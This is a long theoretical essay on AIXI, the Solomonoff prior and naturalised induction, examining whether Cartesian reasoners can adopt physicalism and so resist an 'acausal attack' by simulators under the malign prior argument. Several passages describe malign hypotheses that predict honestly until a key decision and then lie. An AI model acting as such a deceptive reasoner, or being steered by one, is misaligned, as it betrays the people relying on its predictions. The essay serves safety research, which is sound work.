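*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) takes up a complaint by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that reasoners with a universal prior, such as AIXI, treat the world as a machine for producing their experiences. Bensinger added that AIXI could not form the idea that its future behaviour depends on a physical object holding its memories. A commenter answered that if naturalised induction is a computer program, AIXI's hypotheses already include it, because they include every program.

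Suppose somebody has written the correct method as a program. It takes in the observations so far, works out which universes might contain it, and prints a probability for the next observation. The program defines a computable probability distribution, so dominance applies. In the long run, the Cartesian reasoner would predict almost as well as a physicalist one, even if nobody had told it about physicalism.

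AIXI's hypotheses also include programs in which damage to its hardware brings low rewards. A commenter called matheist suggested how a reasoner might learn to favour such programs. In matheist's example, several copies of AIXItl (a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time) share a room with cameras and mirrors and can read each other's records of observations and rewards. After some years, one copy might find that the shortest program for all these records computes its own record the same way as the others'. If somebody then dropped an anvil on one machine, the others would read garbage from it, infer that an anvil would do the same to them, and avoid anvils.

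Another reader had already raised two objections to a simpler version with two agents. An agent that watches its twin's destruction receives one more input like all the others, and its own inputs continue. A full model of either agent is also too large to be one of its hypotheses. The second objection applies only weakly to matheist's room, because the machines there need only a rough generalisation about things built like themselves, which can be short. Bensinger conceded in the same discussion that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI began without a conception of death and eventually developed one.

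Even so, an agent that avoids anvils may not be close to resisting an acausal attack. The machines in the room can learn from their records because the one under the anvil produces garbage and the others don't. But until the attackers lie, their hypothesis and the physicalist program predict the same records, so the prior decides between them. Bensinger's main answer to the first commenter is that the prior gives physicalist programs too little weight.

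A reasoner with limited computing power might come across physicalism in another way. Commenters on the former sceptic's essay discuss a version of Solomonoff's method that considers only programs below some length and running time. The limit on running time would probably exclude our universe, which takes an enormous amount of computation to simulate. One commenter suggests that the method would then succeed by searching until it found another program that predicts well, perhaps a more efficient method of induction with a sensible prior of its own. The Cartesian reasoner would in effect hand its predictions over to a better reasoner. But the same discussion raises the worry that this program might have goals. A search that selects only for good predictions can't distinguish a helpful reasoner from a malign one that is waiting to lie.

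### Do advanced minds converge?

Premise 3 would follow if all sufficiently advanced minds came to reason alike, and their reasoning was physicalist. Kosoy has suggested something close to this. In a review of infra-Bayesian physicalism a year after its publication, she called the theory her "best guess" about naturalised induction and about a conjectured "attractor submanifold" in the space of minds, by which she means the type of mind to which all sufficiently advanced minds eventually converge.

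She puts this very tentatively. She mentions in passing her conjecture that the attractor exists and her guess that it looks something like her theory. In her interview with Filan, she said physicalism might "arise by itself" but that she and Appel were "still a little confused" about this. She thought certain Cartesian reasoners might discover it if they could run short versions of their own program on a computer, though a reasoner that was physicalist from the start would still have some advantages.

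Kosoy also reports a serious objection to her own theory. The theory requires a reasoner to regard a universe that runs more computations as at least as good as one that runs fewer. It follows that the destruction of everything is always the worst possible outcome, and that an extra copy of the reasoner never makes things worse, however miserable its life. People can easily imagine fates worse than death, and Kosoy says that every solution she knows of requires accepting some strange philosophical conclusion. This makes it doubtful that all advanced minds would converge on the theory in its present form. The affirmative case doesn't require them to, because any form of physicalism would satisfy premise 3.

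It is harder to explain why a mind would move towards the attractor. AIXI is about as advanced as a reasoner can be on some definitions, and it never changes its prior. A "sufficiently advanced" mind must therefore have something that AIXI lacks, such as the ability and the wish to revise its own foundations. Requiring this would come close to assuming premise 3. The attackers would also have plenty of time if convergence happens only "eventually".

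### A sceptic's change of mind

The arguments so far assume that a Cartesian reasoner makes a mistake when it accepts the malign hypothesis. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes the view its author held as a sceptic, which denied this. On that view, the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal distribution, is the proper way to form beliefs. If it gives serious weight to a simulation whose owners will interfere, we should take that possibility seriously too. The reasoner would be responding correctly to its situation, so nobody would have attacked it and it would have no fault to correct.

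Conversations at a conference on agent foundations, especially with the researcher Sam Eisenstat, partly changed the sceptic's mind. The decisive point was that a reasoner with the Solomonoff prior does not expect to be running on a computer. We know that anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of it, so a sensible reasoner should expect its observations to arrive through a machine or a brain. A reasoner with the Solomonoff prior is surprised to find that its data come from a robot's sensors, whereas a physicalist reasoner would not be. The malign hypothesis then gains credit for explaining the surprise, as it did for Kosoy's Holy One.

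The essay compares this to an argument one might make to someone who believes that mind and body are separate. The argument is that you were unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you, and you should find out what He wants. Its short form is "I think, therefore God exists", and Descartes tried to argue for something like it.

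The revision helps the affirmative case in one respect, because it traces the fault to a single missing fact, that the reasoner runs on a computer, which a general reasoner could surely discover. But the Solomonoff reasoner can also discover this from its observations, and by then the malign hypothesis has already gained weight from the surprise. To undo that gain, the reasoner would have to change its starting weights as if it had expected to be running on a computer all along.

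One of the author's many remaining doubts about the attack is how much the attackers gain by choosing only important targets. An honest program could describe the attackers' simple universe, define intelligence as whatever comes to fill it, and use that definition to find observers in its own universe. Picking out an observer then can't take many more bits than describing the attackers' physics, which the malign hypothesis also has to do. So the attackers would not have an enormous advantage. This assumes that both hypotheses also have to specify the victim's laws of physics, which isn't so in the worked example above, where 50 bits are enough to pick out the target.

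The attackers' universe also has to produce intelligent life by itself. If its program included a definition of intelligence, a shorter program could use the same definition to find the real observer. Life must evolve fairly soon, since a very late moment may take many bits to specify, though Xu replies that some enormous numbers have short descriptions. The attackers have to care a great deal about other universes, which the author suspects is a philosophical mistake. The victim's universe should be simple too, because otherwise the attackers would have to run far more simulations to include it.

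The attack may also weaken over time. The attackers would interfere after important moments that have short descriptions, and the author argues that such moments must become rarer because there are only so many short descriptions. A reasoner that has lived through many of them without interference should gradually conclude that it isn't in such a simulation, though this could take many years. Wei Dai, whose reply the essay quotes, adds that attackers could stop each simulation soon after interfering and use the computing power to start a new one from a history without interference. The simulations would then keep their combined weight however long the real reasoner went undisturbed. The author still guesses that the universal distribution is probably not malign "in practice".

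### Representing a theory and reasoning by it

A Cartesian reasoner that can run the correct method as a program does not thereby use it to form its own beliefs, just as AIXI can predict what a physicalist would say without reasoning like one. The program may output odds of a million to one against a simulation, but in the worked example the reasoner's own prior still favours the malign hypothesis by 10^30 to 1.

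The arguments from ability and from the hypothesis space take the reasoner this far. To go further, it would need either enough initial weight on physicalism for ordinary updating to favour it in time, or a reason to replace its prior that it would accept while still using that prior. The objections to the affirmative case are that a Cartesian reasoner has neither.

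## The objection from priors

The objection is that a Cartesian prior gives physicalism so little weight that no realistic amount of evidence could make up for it. A more capable reasoner finds more hypotheses, works out more of their consequences and makes fewer mistakes in updating, but it still starts from the same prior. If that prior is bad, even a perfect reasoner will draw the bad conclusions it implies.

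### Physicalist about everyone but itself

Bensinger accepts that some of AIXI's programs simulate a scientist who is a physicalist about herself, and that AIXI could use her as an adviser on machines like AIXI. But AIXI has no hypothesis that is physicalist about AIXI, because none of its hypotheses represents a thing in the world as the agent now weighing them. In Bensinger's words, AIXI can entertain "every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical hypothesis". An indexical hypothesis is about which part of the world one is. A map that shows every room in a building can lack this kind of information if it has no "you are here" arrow.

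Giving AIXI more information about its hardware doesn't lead it to conclude that its thinking depends on that hardware. Suppose engineers point a sensor at the cells that store AIXI's memories. AIXI will learn to predict the sensor's readings, including how they change after a blow to the casing, but Bensinger argues that it will remain confident that damage to its body can't corrupt its memories. AIXI plans on the assumption that it will always choose its actions using the complete record of its past, and the sensor only adds readings to that record. Bensinger concludes that his own thinking depends on his brain because he sees that other people's thinking depends on theirs and takes himself to be like them. AIXI has no hypothesis that would let it draw the same conclusion about itself.

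One commenter disagreed because some of AIXI's programs describe a world in which, after AIXI's first action, a part of the program called AGENT makes all the later choices. AIXI could work out that damaging AGENT will lower its future rewards, which is close to understanding that it has a body. The commenter conceded that AIXI might not learn to give such programs a high weight before making an irreversible mistake. People manage this through innate expectations and teaching, and the commenter supposed that something similar could work for AIXI. But innate expectations are part of a prior, so this remedy requires somebody to supply a better prior.

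Bensinger also makes the stronger claim that for every program that reasons as a physicalist, there is a simpler one that gives the same account of the past and then predicts something no physicalist would. The commenter who had first raised the point about AIXI's hypotheses had the opposite intuition. To predict that AIXI's experiences will continue after an anvil has crushed its hardware, a program must make that hardware an exception to the laws that govern everything else, and exceptions take extra bits. Someone replied that every program to which AIXI gives much weight already singles out that hardware, since the program has to print what reaches it. The first commenter answered that a program can specify which hardware receives the inputs without falsely exempting it from physics.

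The commenter seems to be right about many accidents. If a program computes the physics of the room and reads off the camera, it will keep reading the same place after the anvil lands and print whatever a crushed camera produces. But this doesn't help against an acausal attack. The malign hypothesis uses the laws of the attackers' universe, where the attackers' choices produce the false prediction, so it doesn't exempt the reasoner's hardware from any physical law.

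Bensinger also published replies from three anonymous specialists on AIXI. One granted that AIXI can't fully understand its own workings, but suspected that no agent can, people included. The specialist argued that people can still learn how their observations depend on their past observations and actions, and that AIXI does the same. AIXI might drop an anvil on itself before it learnt better, but on this view so might any learner, and knowing its own algorithm wouldn't help. The specialist suggested that trainers could keep AIXI safe as parents do a child, by making sure that dangerous experiments went badly for it early on.

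The same specialist argued that AIXI can treat damage to the machine as a change in its environment. This works for a faulty arm but is less convincing for a faulty memory, because AIXI must correctly remember which action it chose to notice the change.

Another specialist considered Bensinger's argument good philosophy, but thought it would matter only once AIXI was far more intelligent than a human. That may be true of anvils, but it offers little reassurance about acausal attack, which works only on a reasoner that is already very good at thinking about other universes. Training by reward has a similar limit, because a trainer who can punish AIXI for lifting an anvil still can't punish a false belief about simulators that hasn't yet affected its behaviour.

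### The cost of the source code

Kosoy and Appel quantify how much weight a Cartesian prior gives to physicalism. The affirmative case assumed that somebody had written the correct method as a program, which a Cartesian reasoner would learn to match. For a reasoner that cares only about its own observations, such a program would have to find where the reasoner is running in each possible universe.

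To search a universe for the reasoner, the program must contain the reasoner's source code, and the full length of that code counts towards the program's description length. AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no finite source code, and no program can search a universe for it. AIXI can simulate physicalists who reason about themselves or about some computable approximation of AIXI, but it can't give any weight to a physicalist prior about AIXI itself.

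A computable reasoner does have source code, but Kosoy and Appel argue that a highly intelligent one must have a lot of it. They measure an agent's intelligence by comparing it with policies (complete rules for acting) drawn at random, with simpler policies more likely to be drawn. If a random policy has a probability of 2^(−g) of doing at least as well as the agent, the agent's intelligence is g bits. If the agent's own policy takes K bits to describe, it is drawn with a probability of about 2^(−K). That policy does exactly as well as the agent, so g can't be much greater than K. The agent's description length therefore limits its intelligence, and a highly intelligent Cartesian agent must give physicalism a very low weight.

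For example, an agent whose source code can't be compressed below a million bits might compare a physicalist program that includes this code with a Cartesian program that doesn't but is otherwise the same length. The prior odds for physicalism are 2^(−1,000,000), or about 1 in 10^301,030. If both programs give every observation the same probability, the odds never change. If the physicalist program gives each observation twice the probability that its rival does, the odds become even after a million observations. If it does so for only one observation in a thousand, and the programs agree on the rest, that takes a billion observations. If the rival is a malign hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the true one until the decision that matters, the evidence that would separate them comes too late.

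The penalty is a million bits only if the code cannot be compressed below that length. One way to compress it is to compute the universe that contains the agent, find the machine and copy the code from its memory. In the earlier worked example, the universe took 400 bits to describe and the bridge rule another 300. If finding the machine's memory takes about as many bits as the bridge rule, the code takes roughly 700 bits, however long it is when written out. That is a far smaller penalty, but the physicalist program would still be longer than the 600-bit malign one, and it would in effect include the bridge rule that physicalism was meant to do without.

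A defender of the Solomonoff prior may doubt that the length matters much, since the usual guarantee is that a reasoner needs only about a thousand bits of surprise to learn to predict as well as any thousand-bit program. Kosoy and Appel reply that accumulating this much surprise can take far longer than one might expect, especially for an agent that learns by acting. In their example, an agent gets a reward only if it enters the right password. A password of 20 binary digits adds only 20 bits to the true hypothesis, but the agent may need a million attempts to find it. With 40 digits, it may need a trillion. The guarantee still holds, because each failed attempt is hardly surprising and so teaches the agent hardly anything.

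They add that learning tends to slow down once the obviously bad hypotheses have been ruled out. The remaining hypotheses all predict fairly well, so few observations distinguish them, and a malign hypothesis would be among the last to be ruled out.

The argument also works in reverse. To express a Cartesian hypothesis in physicalist terms, you have to describe a universe whose laws deliver certain inputs to one particular program, so the description must include that program's source code. An intelligent physicalist therefore gives very little weight to dualism, for the same reason that an intelligent Cartesian gives very little to physicalism. If an agent's mind really were outside the physical world, behind a Cartesian boundary, a physicalist prior would make this very hard for the agent to learn.

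This symmetry counts against the idea that all advanced minds converge. Two equally intelligent agents could start with opposite views, see the same evidence and each remain confident for as long as they exist. Each would also find the other's view contrived by its own measure of simplicity. But this result depends on how one measures description length. Kosoy and Appel suggest that, for agents that care only about their own observations, measuring length relative to the agent's own code might make the two views roughly equivalent. They treat agents with limited computing power separately. Such an agent can be intelligent without long source code, but the number of states its environment can be in might create a similar penalty.

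### Which beliefs differ

Even odds as extreme as 2^(−1,000,000) would usually not affect a reasoner's behaviour, because a Cartesian and a physicalist can agree about the weather, the chemistry of iron and the orbit of Mars. They disagree about events that are easy to describe from the reasoner's viewpoint and hard to describe from any other.

The towel over the camera is one such event. Suppose "all pixels are black" takes 20 bits to describe in terms of the reasoner's inputs. Before anyone has covered its camera, a Cartesian reasoner gives a probability of very roughly one in a million to hypotheses on which the world changes completely when the picture goes dark. Kosoy and Appel estimate that a physicalist needs about as many bits to specify the same exception as there are in the agent's source code. If that code is a million bits long, the physicalist gives the exception a probability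 of about 2^(−1,000,000).

A one-in-a-million chance matters because many other events are just as easy to describe from the reasoner's viewpoint, such as the picture turning white or freezing, or the billionth frame arriving. The Cartesian reasoner has some unwarranted doubt about each event the first time it happens, but the outcome then refutes any program that predicted a change. Experience therefore removes these errors one at a time, which is enough for a reasoner that can tolerate being wrong once about each kind of event.

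Beliefs about the reasoner's origin are harder to correct. A Cartesian reasoner could learn from laboratory reports that heavy antibiotic use breeds resistant bacteria, but unlike people, it couldn't count its own existence as evidence for evolution.

Suppose two theories fit all the laboratory results equally well, but a machine like the reasoner was almost certain to be built under the first and had a one-in-a-million chance of being built under the second. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis may contain any number of copies of the reasoner, including none, and hypotheses on which the reasoner probably exists have more influence on its choices. A physicalist would give the first theory roughly a million times as much weight as the second, while a Cartesian would weight them equally. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because the reasoner exists in every experiment it will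 carry out.

A related gap is that a Solomonoff reasoner can't make what Christiano and Xu call the anthropic update. Attackers can, which gives them a head start. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests that a naturalised version of Solomonoff's method might make the update, but people would have to invent that version. The essay also predicts the same problem for neural networks large enough to simulate the Game of Life, not only for reasoners that use the Solomonoff prior.

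### Is there one right prior to find?

A reasoner that set out to replace its prior would need a standard for choosing a better one. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but how simple a hypothesis is depends on the universal computer, or programming language, used to measure it. Suppose you have seen ten 0s in a row. In an ordinary programming language, the program that prints 0 forever is shorter than the one that prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s. But you could design a language in which a single command means "ten 0s, then 1s forever" and printing only 0s takes several lines. A reasoner that measured simplicity in this language would expect the next symbol to be a 1.

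The choice of computer can also affect how simple physicalism looks. One computer might have a built-in command for finding a given program in a simulated world, which would make physicalist hypotheses short. Another might have a built-in command for reading messages from simulators. Simplicity measured on each computer would favour whatever its built-in commands make short, so a Cartesian reasoner that looked for the simplest prior by its own measure might find that it already had that prior.

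The usual defence is that the choice of computer eventually stops mattering. Any two versions of the Solomonoff prior dominate each other, because each computer can run a translator for the other's programs, and the two priors will almost surely come to agree given enough data. One could then say there is a single correct method, apart from differences that evidence removes.

Putnam's argument, which showed that no computer can run Solomonoff's method, is also a problem for this defence. He made it in 1963 against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg presents it, Putnam required a universal method of prediction to eventually detect every pattern that a computer could generate, and to be one that a computer could carry out. No method can meet both conditions, because a computer that can calculate the method's predictions can also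 generate a sequence that defeats them.

Solomonoff's method meets the first condition, and its defenders hoped that it came close enough to the second. Nobody can compute the weight M(x), but you can approach it from below by running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one whose output begins with x. The total never falls, so it never moves further from the true value.

This doesn't carry over to the predictions, because each is the ratio of two such totals and can move either way as they grow. Sterkenburg proves this with a second version of Putnam's construction. Suppose you could approach the predictions from below too. You could then write 1s until you confirmed that the predicted probability of another 1 was above one half, which must happen eventually because the method learns every computable sequence, including an endless string of 1s. You would then write a 0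 and repeat the process for ever. A computer could generate the whole sequence, but the method would be wrong at every 0 and would never learn it. Since Solomonoff's method does learn every computable sequence, its predictions can't be approached from below. You can still compute a series of estimates that converges to the right prediction, but you never know how far off you are or whether the latest estimate is better than the one before.

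Putnam's construction gives another reason to think that capable predictors need long programs. The sequence that defeats a predictor is generated by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction, so it takes only slightly more bits to describe than the predictor does. A computable predictor that could learn every rule of up to a million bits would therefore need to be about a million bits long.

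Sterkenburg also reports a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth draws from these results. When critics object that the Solomonoff prior depends on an arbitrary choice of computer, its defenders answer that all versions of it converge. When critics object that nobody can compute it, the defenders answer that one can use a computable approximation. Neth argues that they can't give both answers, because computable approximations need not converge. Each approximation assigns probability zero to some computable sequence, and different approximations may rule out different ones. Two reasoners who use different approximations can then see the same evidence forever and never agree, and their beliefs may even move further apart.

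Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, given a suitable choice of computer, so advice to approximate the ideal doesn't rule out any computable method. Every usable method must have an inductive bias, meaning that it assumes the world is one way rather than another and does badly if that assumption is wrong. On this view, a reasoner can be general in the range of subjects it studies but still has to make assumptions about the world.

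If this is right, premise 1 of the affirmative case needs care. There may still be a fact about whether a given reasoner is part of the physical world, since Putnam's argument is only about methods of prediction. But the theory of universal prediction does not guarantee that a finite Cartesian reasoner and a finite physicalist one will come to agree about it. Even if physicalism is true and a good bias for a reasoner to have, a reasoner that starts without it might never acquire it.

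Yudkowsky makes the more general claim that no argument compels every possible mind. A mind is a system that moves from one state to another, so for any mind that hears an argument and accepts its conclusion, there could be another that hears it and doesn't. For example, a reasoner might expect whatever has happened most often to stop happening. If told that its method has always failed, it would take this as a reason to expect success next time.

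This reasoner would be incompetent at almost everything, so a defender of the affirmative case can fairly restrict it to capable minds. Yudkowsky's point shows that a strong argument isn't enough by itself, and that something about the mind has to make it respond. It doesn't show that a capable mind would resist the argument for physicalism. Predictive success isn't enough either, because AIXI predicts well and still never changes its prior. The defender needs to identify some other ability that would lead a reasoner from Cartesian beliefs to physicalist ones.

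### Reasoners without a fixed prior

The best reply to this objection is that real reasoners don't use one fixed prior. A physicist in 1890 had no stored probability for quantum mechanics, because nobody had thought of it. When the theory arrived, physicists judged it by argument, by how well it explained existing results, and by experiment. A general reasoner that worked this way could judge physicalism on its merits when it first thought of it, without using the prior of 2^(−1,000,000).

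This reply has a formal answer. Sterkenburg notes that methods of prediction correspond to probability distributions over sequences. If a rule assigns a nonzero probability to each possible next symbol after every string, multiplying those probabilities along a string gives a weight for the whole string. These weights form a prior, and updating that prior reproduces the rule's predictions exactly. This holds even for a reasoner that predicts like a Cartesian for the first thousand symbols, then decides that this was a mistake and predicts like a physicalist. Judged only by its predictions, such a reasoner had a single prior from the start, and that prior already included the change of mind.

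So a reasoner can't escape Putnam's argument by revising its prior. If a computer can run the whole process, revisions included, there is a computable sequence that it will never learn. But the penalty for source code applies to a reasoner that weights programs for its own inputs by their length, and a prior reconstructed from a reasoner's behaviour need not do that. It may give physicalism a weight of one half or one in a thousand. Some critics of Bayesianism complain that one can reconstruct any conclusion afterwards as the result of updating some prior. For the same reason, we can't infer which conclusions a reasoner will reach from the fact that such a prior exists.

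The reply therefore succeeds against the claim that every capable Cartesian reasoner must give physicalism a negligible weight. The claim holds for AIXI and its close relatives, but nobody has shown that it holds for a reasoner that can invent hypotheses and judge them by argument. The reply does not explain why such a reasoner would revise its beliefs towards physicalism and not towards something else. If it began with a Cartesian idea of simplicity, it would need a reason to adopt a physicist's idea instead, and it would have to find that reason convincing while it still held the Cartesian one.

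## Reasoners that can run and study their own code

The source-code penalty assumes that a physicalist hypothesis must include the reasoner's full program. But a short reference can be enough to identify something long, as a title is enough to find a book for anyone with access to a library. Vanessa Kosoy has suggested that a reasoner with a computer could refer to itself in a similar way. A physicalist hypothesis might then start with enough weight for ordinary updating to favour it, and the reasoner could keep its old prior.

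### Learning what programs do

In 2019 Kosoy proposed a kind of agent she called a Turing reinforcement learner. Like AIXI, it learns from rewards, but it also has a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time and read the output.

The agent treats these outputs as facts to learn. Its prior contains a little about computation, such as that the same program always gives the same answer, and the agent must learn the rest by running programs and generalising from the results.

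Kosoy's agent can use hypotheses that describe part of the world by naming a program. For example, it might suspect that the tide in a certain harbour follows the output of a program P. This hypothesis need not describe the rest of the world, and the agent can hold it before running P, then run P when it wants a prediction. The agent decides which programs are worth running and when, whereas in the usual theory a hypothesis is either in the prior or not, which fixes in advance what the agent uses computing power on.

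This lets the agent learn about the world by thinking. Suppose a short program, P, takes two days to compute tomorrow's tide. Because P is short, the agent needs only a few observations to learn that the tide follows it, but the answers come too late to be useful. A much longer program, Q, prints the same numbers in a second. Learning from the tides alone that they follow Q would take very many observations, because the prior gives long programs so little weight. But the agent can compare P and Q on its computer when it has nothing else to do. Once it has learnt that they agree, it can use Q to predict the tide.

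The agent has then used computing time instead of observations to make up for Q's length. An agent that could learn about its own program this way might need far fewer observations to overcome the source-code penalty.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research programme, renames these agents "metacognitive" and describes how one could put its whole prior inside a hypothesis. "The world is drawn from the Solomonoff prior" is a short hypothesis, even though the prior is uncomputable. If the world is computable, an agent with this hypothesis is uncertain only about what programs do. If running most programs does no lasting harm, an agent that survives long enough can learn most of the facts about them, and so come close to the best behaviour the prior allows. Kosoy adds that the agent could arguably use what it learns to improve how it learns.

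This use of the computer would not help against acausal attack, because an agent that learnt exactly what the Solomonoff prior implies would also learn what the attackers' programs contribute to that prior. To escape the penalty, the agent has to use the computer to refer to itself.

The proposal is still a research programme. One starting point Kosoy suggests is an existing method for learning finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. The learner can run the unknown machine on any input, and it gets a counterexample whenever its guess about the machine is wrong. The number of runs and guesses it needs grows only as a power of the number of states, but a general reasoner's own program is much harder to learn than a finite automaton.

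### The halting-oracle case

In her interview with Filan, Kosoy gave a toy example in which AIXI's computer contains a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any program will ever finish. No real computer can do this for every program. AIXI can't represent a physicalist hypothesis about itself because it has no finite source code.

An ordinary computer cannot compute the weights behind AIXI's predictions exactly, because a program that has printed nothing for a year may still print something. The oracle settles every such case, so a short program on a computer with the oracle can implement AIXI. However, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI may be too hard to compute even with the oracle if it must choose exactly the best action. The short program might then have to choose actions that are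 very nearly the best.

AIXI can now describe a universe without a special viewpoint, specify the short program, and expect to observe whatever inputs that program receives there. AIXI's hypotheses are ordinary programs and can't consult an oracle, but in Kosoy's set-up they don't have to, because a hypothesis can specify a program for the agent to run on the computer. The physicalist hypothesis now has a finite description length instead of an infinite one.

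But an agent that can state physicalism may still give it too little weight, because a finite description can be too long. In the earlier worked example, whose numbers are illustrative, the true universe took 400 bits to describe and the whole malign hypothesis took 600. The physicalist hypothesis includes the description of the true universe, plus a specification of the agent's program and of how to search a universe for it. It is therefore shorter than the malign hypothesis only if these additions take fewer than 200 bits. If they take 150, the prior favours the physicalist hypothesis by 2^50 to 1, and if they take 250, it favours the malign hypothesis by the same factor.

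Real agents have no halting oracle. Kosoy's more general point is that an agent's computer might be able to run short versions of the agent's own program. Or the computer might have a copy of the agent's code in a file. Suppose the code is a million bits long and the agent has read the file. If its hypotheses can leave the file's contents unspecified until the agent reads it, a physicalist hypothesis only has to identify the file, which might take 20 bits. The agent could check that the code was its own by running it on old observations and comparing the results with what it did.

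That would remove most of the source-code penalty, but the attackers' hypothesis might still be favored. It can also predict the contents of the file, and it still has a short rule for reading out data. The physicalist hypothesis would be favored only if locating the agent in the universe took fewer bits than the attackers save.

Because of cases like these, Kosoy answered "maybe" when considering whether certain Cartesian agents could discover physicalism on their own. Starting with a physicalist agent presumably has an advantage in time, since a Cartesian agent has to make the discovery before anyone attacks it. Kosoy also argued that even if every Cartesian agent would discover physicalism unaided, its designers would need a theory of physicalism to understand what it was going to do, because the hypothesis it ended up with would be very different from what they might naively expect.

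### Putting the agent inside the computation

AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them can contain it. This is why it needs the halting oracle. Other researchers have tried to build agents that are no harder to compute than their hypotheses.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring made one of the most radical attempts in "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" (2012). *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) explains that they wanted to drop several of AIXI's unrealistic assumptions, including perfect memory, enormous computing resources and the agent's inability to modify itself. Wyeth and Hutter describe a series of models that place the agent further and further inside the universe's computation. In the most extreme, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment, so anything that changes those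 bits changes the agent.

This seems to include every difficulty of being part of the world, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Kosoy said in the interview that the approach had problems and never really took off. The approach also leaves open what the agent believes. The model's designer places the agent on the tape, but the agent could still reason as a Cartesian, as if it were separate from the world.

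Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, keep more of AIXI. A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs will probably print, including programs that consult the oracle. This seems impossible for the same reason that Putnam's universal predictor was, because a program could ask whether it is more likely to print a 1 than a 0 and then do the opposite.

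The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases. Suppose the contrary program prints a 1 with probability above one half. The oracle must then answer yes, so the program prints a 0 every time, which contradicts the supposition. A probability below one half leads to a contradiction in the same way. But if the probability is exactly one half, the oracle can answer by tossing a fair coin. The program then prints 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the oracle's answers are consistent.

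Researchers at MIRI used this to build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle. The agent is no harder to compute than those programs, so its hypotheses can include the true world even if that world contains the agent. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein later showed that a computer can approximate one such oracle by making guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, and point out that nobody has shown that AIXI itself can be approximated this way. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat self-improvement.

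*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises a different objection. There are many reflective oracles, which give different answers in borderline cases. The results about several agents hold only if all the agents use the same oracle, so in effect somebody must have designed them to be compatible. An agent cannot count on this when it reasons about minds in another universe.

The designers of the agent with a reflective oracle gave it hypotheses in which its world contains reasoners like itself. The agent can therefore use evidence to learn that it is in such a world, without having to discover that such a world is possible.

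### Predicting one's own actions

A simpler change is to make AIXI predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter study a version called joint AIXI, which looks for one program that prints the whole history, including the agent's actions. The same laws can then explain both what the agent does and what happens to it.

Researchers had generally assumed this would fail. The agent still chooses actions by a method that none of its hypotheses can compute, so the true process is outside its set of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask what the agent would learn in the worst case, if an adversary chose its actions.

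In one example world, the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives that number as its reward. A person would see the pattern almost immediately, but joint AIXI never reliably learns it if it takes a certain sequence of actions. The probability it gives to the whole series of rewards it has received then falls towards zero. The sequence of actions has to be uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose it.

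Kosoy described the same difficulty in her interview. A Bayesian reasoner may have the right hypothesis about every second symbol in a sequence but none that fits the rest. It judges each hypothesis on the whole sequence, so poor predictions of the irregular symbols can stop it learning the regular ones. In joint AIXI's history, the actions are the irregular symbols and the rewards are the regular ones. Infra-Bayesian reasoners are meant to avoid this, because a set of probability distributions can specify the regular symbols without specifying the others.

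Wyeth and Hutter also show that joint AIXI eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions the adversary chooses, if it rescales the Solomonoff probabilities of a 0 and a 1 to sum to one. Without rescaling, they sum to less than one because some programs never print another symbol. Whether something similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose hypotheses can include its own way of choosing actions. This agent also predicts its actions and observations together. Its hypotheses are programs that can query an oracle about the agent's own predictions, such as whether it gives a probability above 0.7 to the next symbol being a 1. Ten well-chosen queries locate a probability to within about a thousandth, so a program can work out what the agent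 expects and imitate its planning.

The definition is circular, because the agent's predictions are an average over programs that consult an oracle about those same predictions. The main theorem is that a consistent oracle of this kind exists for every suitable prior, including a Solomonoff prior. The agent's predictions therefore almost surely converge to the truth in any universe on its list, including ones that contain close approximations of the agent. To prove this, Meulemans and colleagues limit how many questions a program may ask the oracle before it prints each symbol, so the agent can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. They show that a version with reflective oracles can plan without that limit.

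This approach also changes which hypotheses are penalised for the complexity of the agent's source code. Every successful hypothesis must now predict the agent's actions, so a Cartesian hypothesis needs something that produces them, just as a physicalist one does. Meulemans and colleagues make the related point that a simplicity prior favours worlds with several similar agents over worlds whose agents have nothing in common, because a program can store the similar agents' shared code once and reuse it.

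Yet their agent is still Cartesian in one respect, because they define a universe as a probability distribution over histories of actions and observations. A program that computes the laws of physics still needs a bridge rule to pick out this agent's history, and attackers can still write the same history somewhere easier to find. The theorem doesn't exclude the attackers' hypothesis, since predictions can converge in the long run and still be badly wrong at the moment the attackers choose.

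Meulemans and colleagues say that their requirements don't cover cases where the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy, so the theory also leaves out damage to the agent, such as an anvil falling on its hardware. As with reflective oracles, the designers decide at the start that the agent is part of what it predicts. The theorems show that an agent built this way can be consistent and can learn, but they don't show that an ordinary Cartesian agent would turn itself into one.

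### What a bounded agent still pays

All these oracles give the agent more computing power than any physical machine could have. A bounded agent lacks that power and is also smaller than the world it has to think about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, and Emmy, who lives inside her world. Emmy can't store even one complete hypothesis about that world, so Demski and Garrabrant argue that she will need ways of updating her beliefs that don't fit the standard Bayesian framework. Partial hypotheses like Kosoy's are one possibility.

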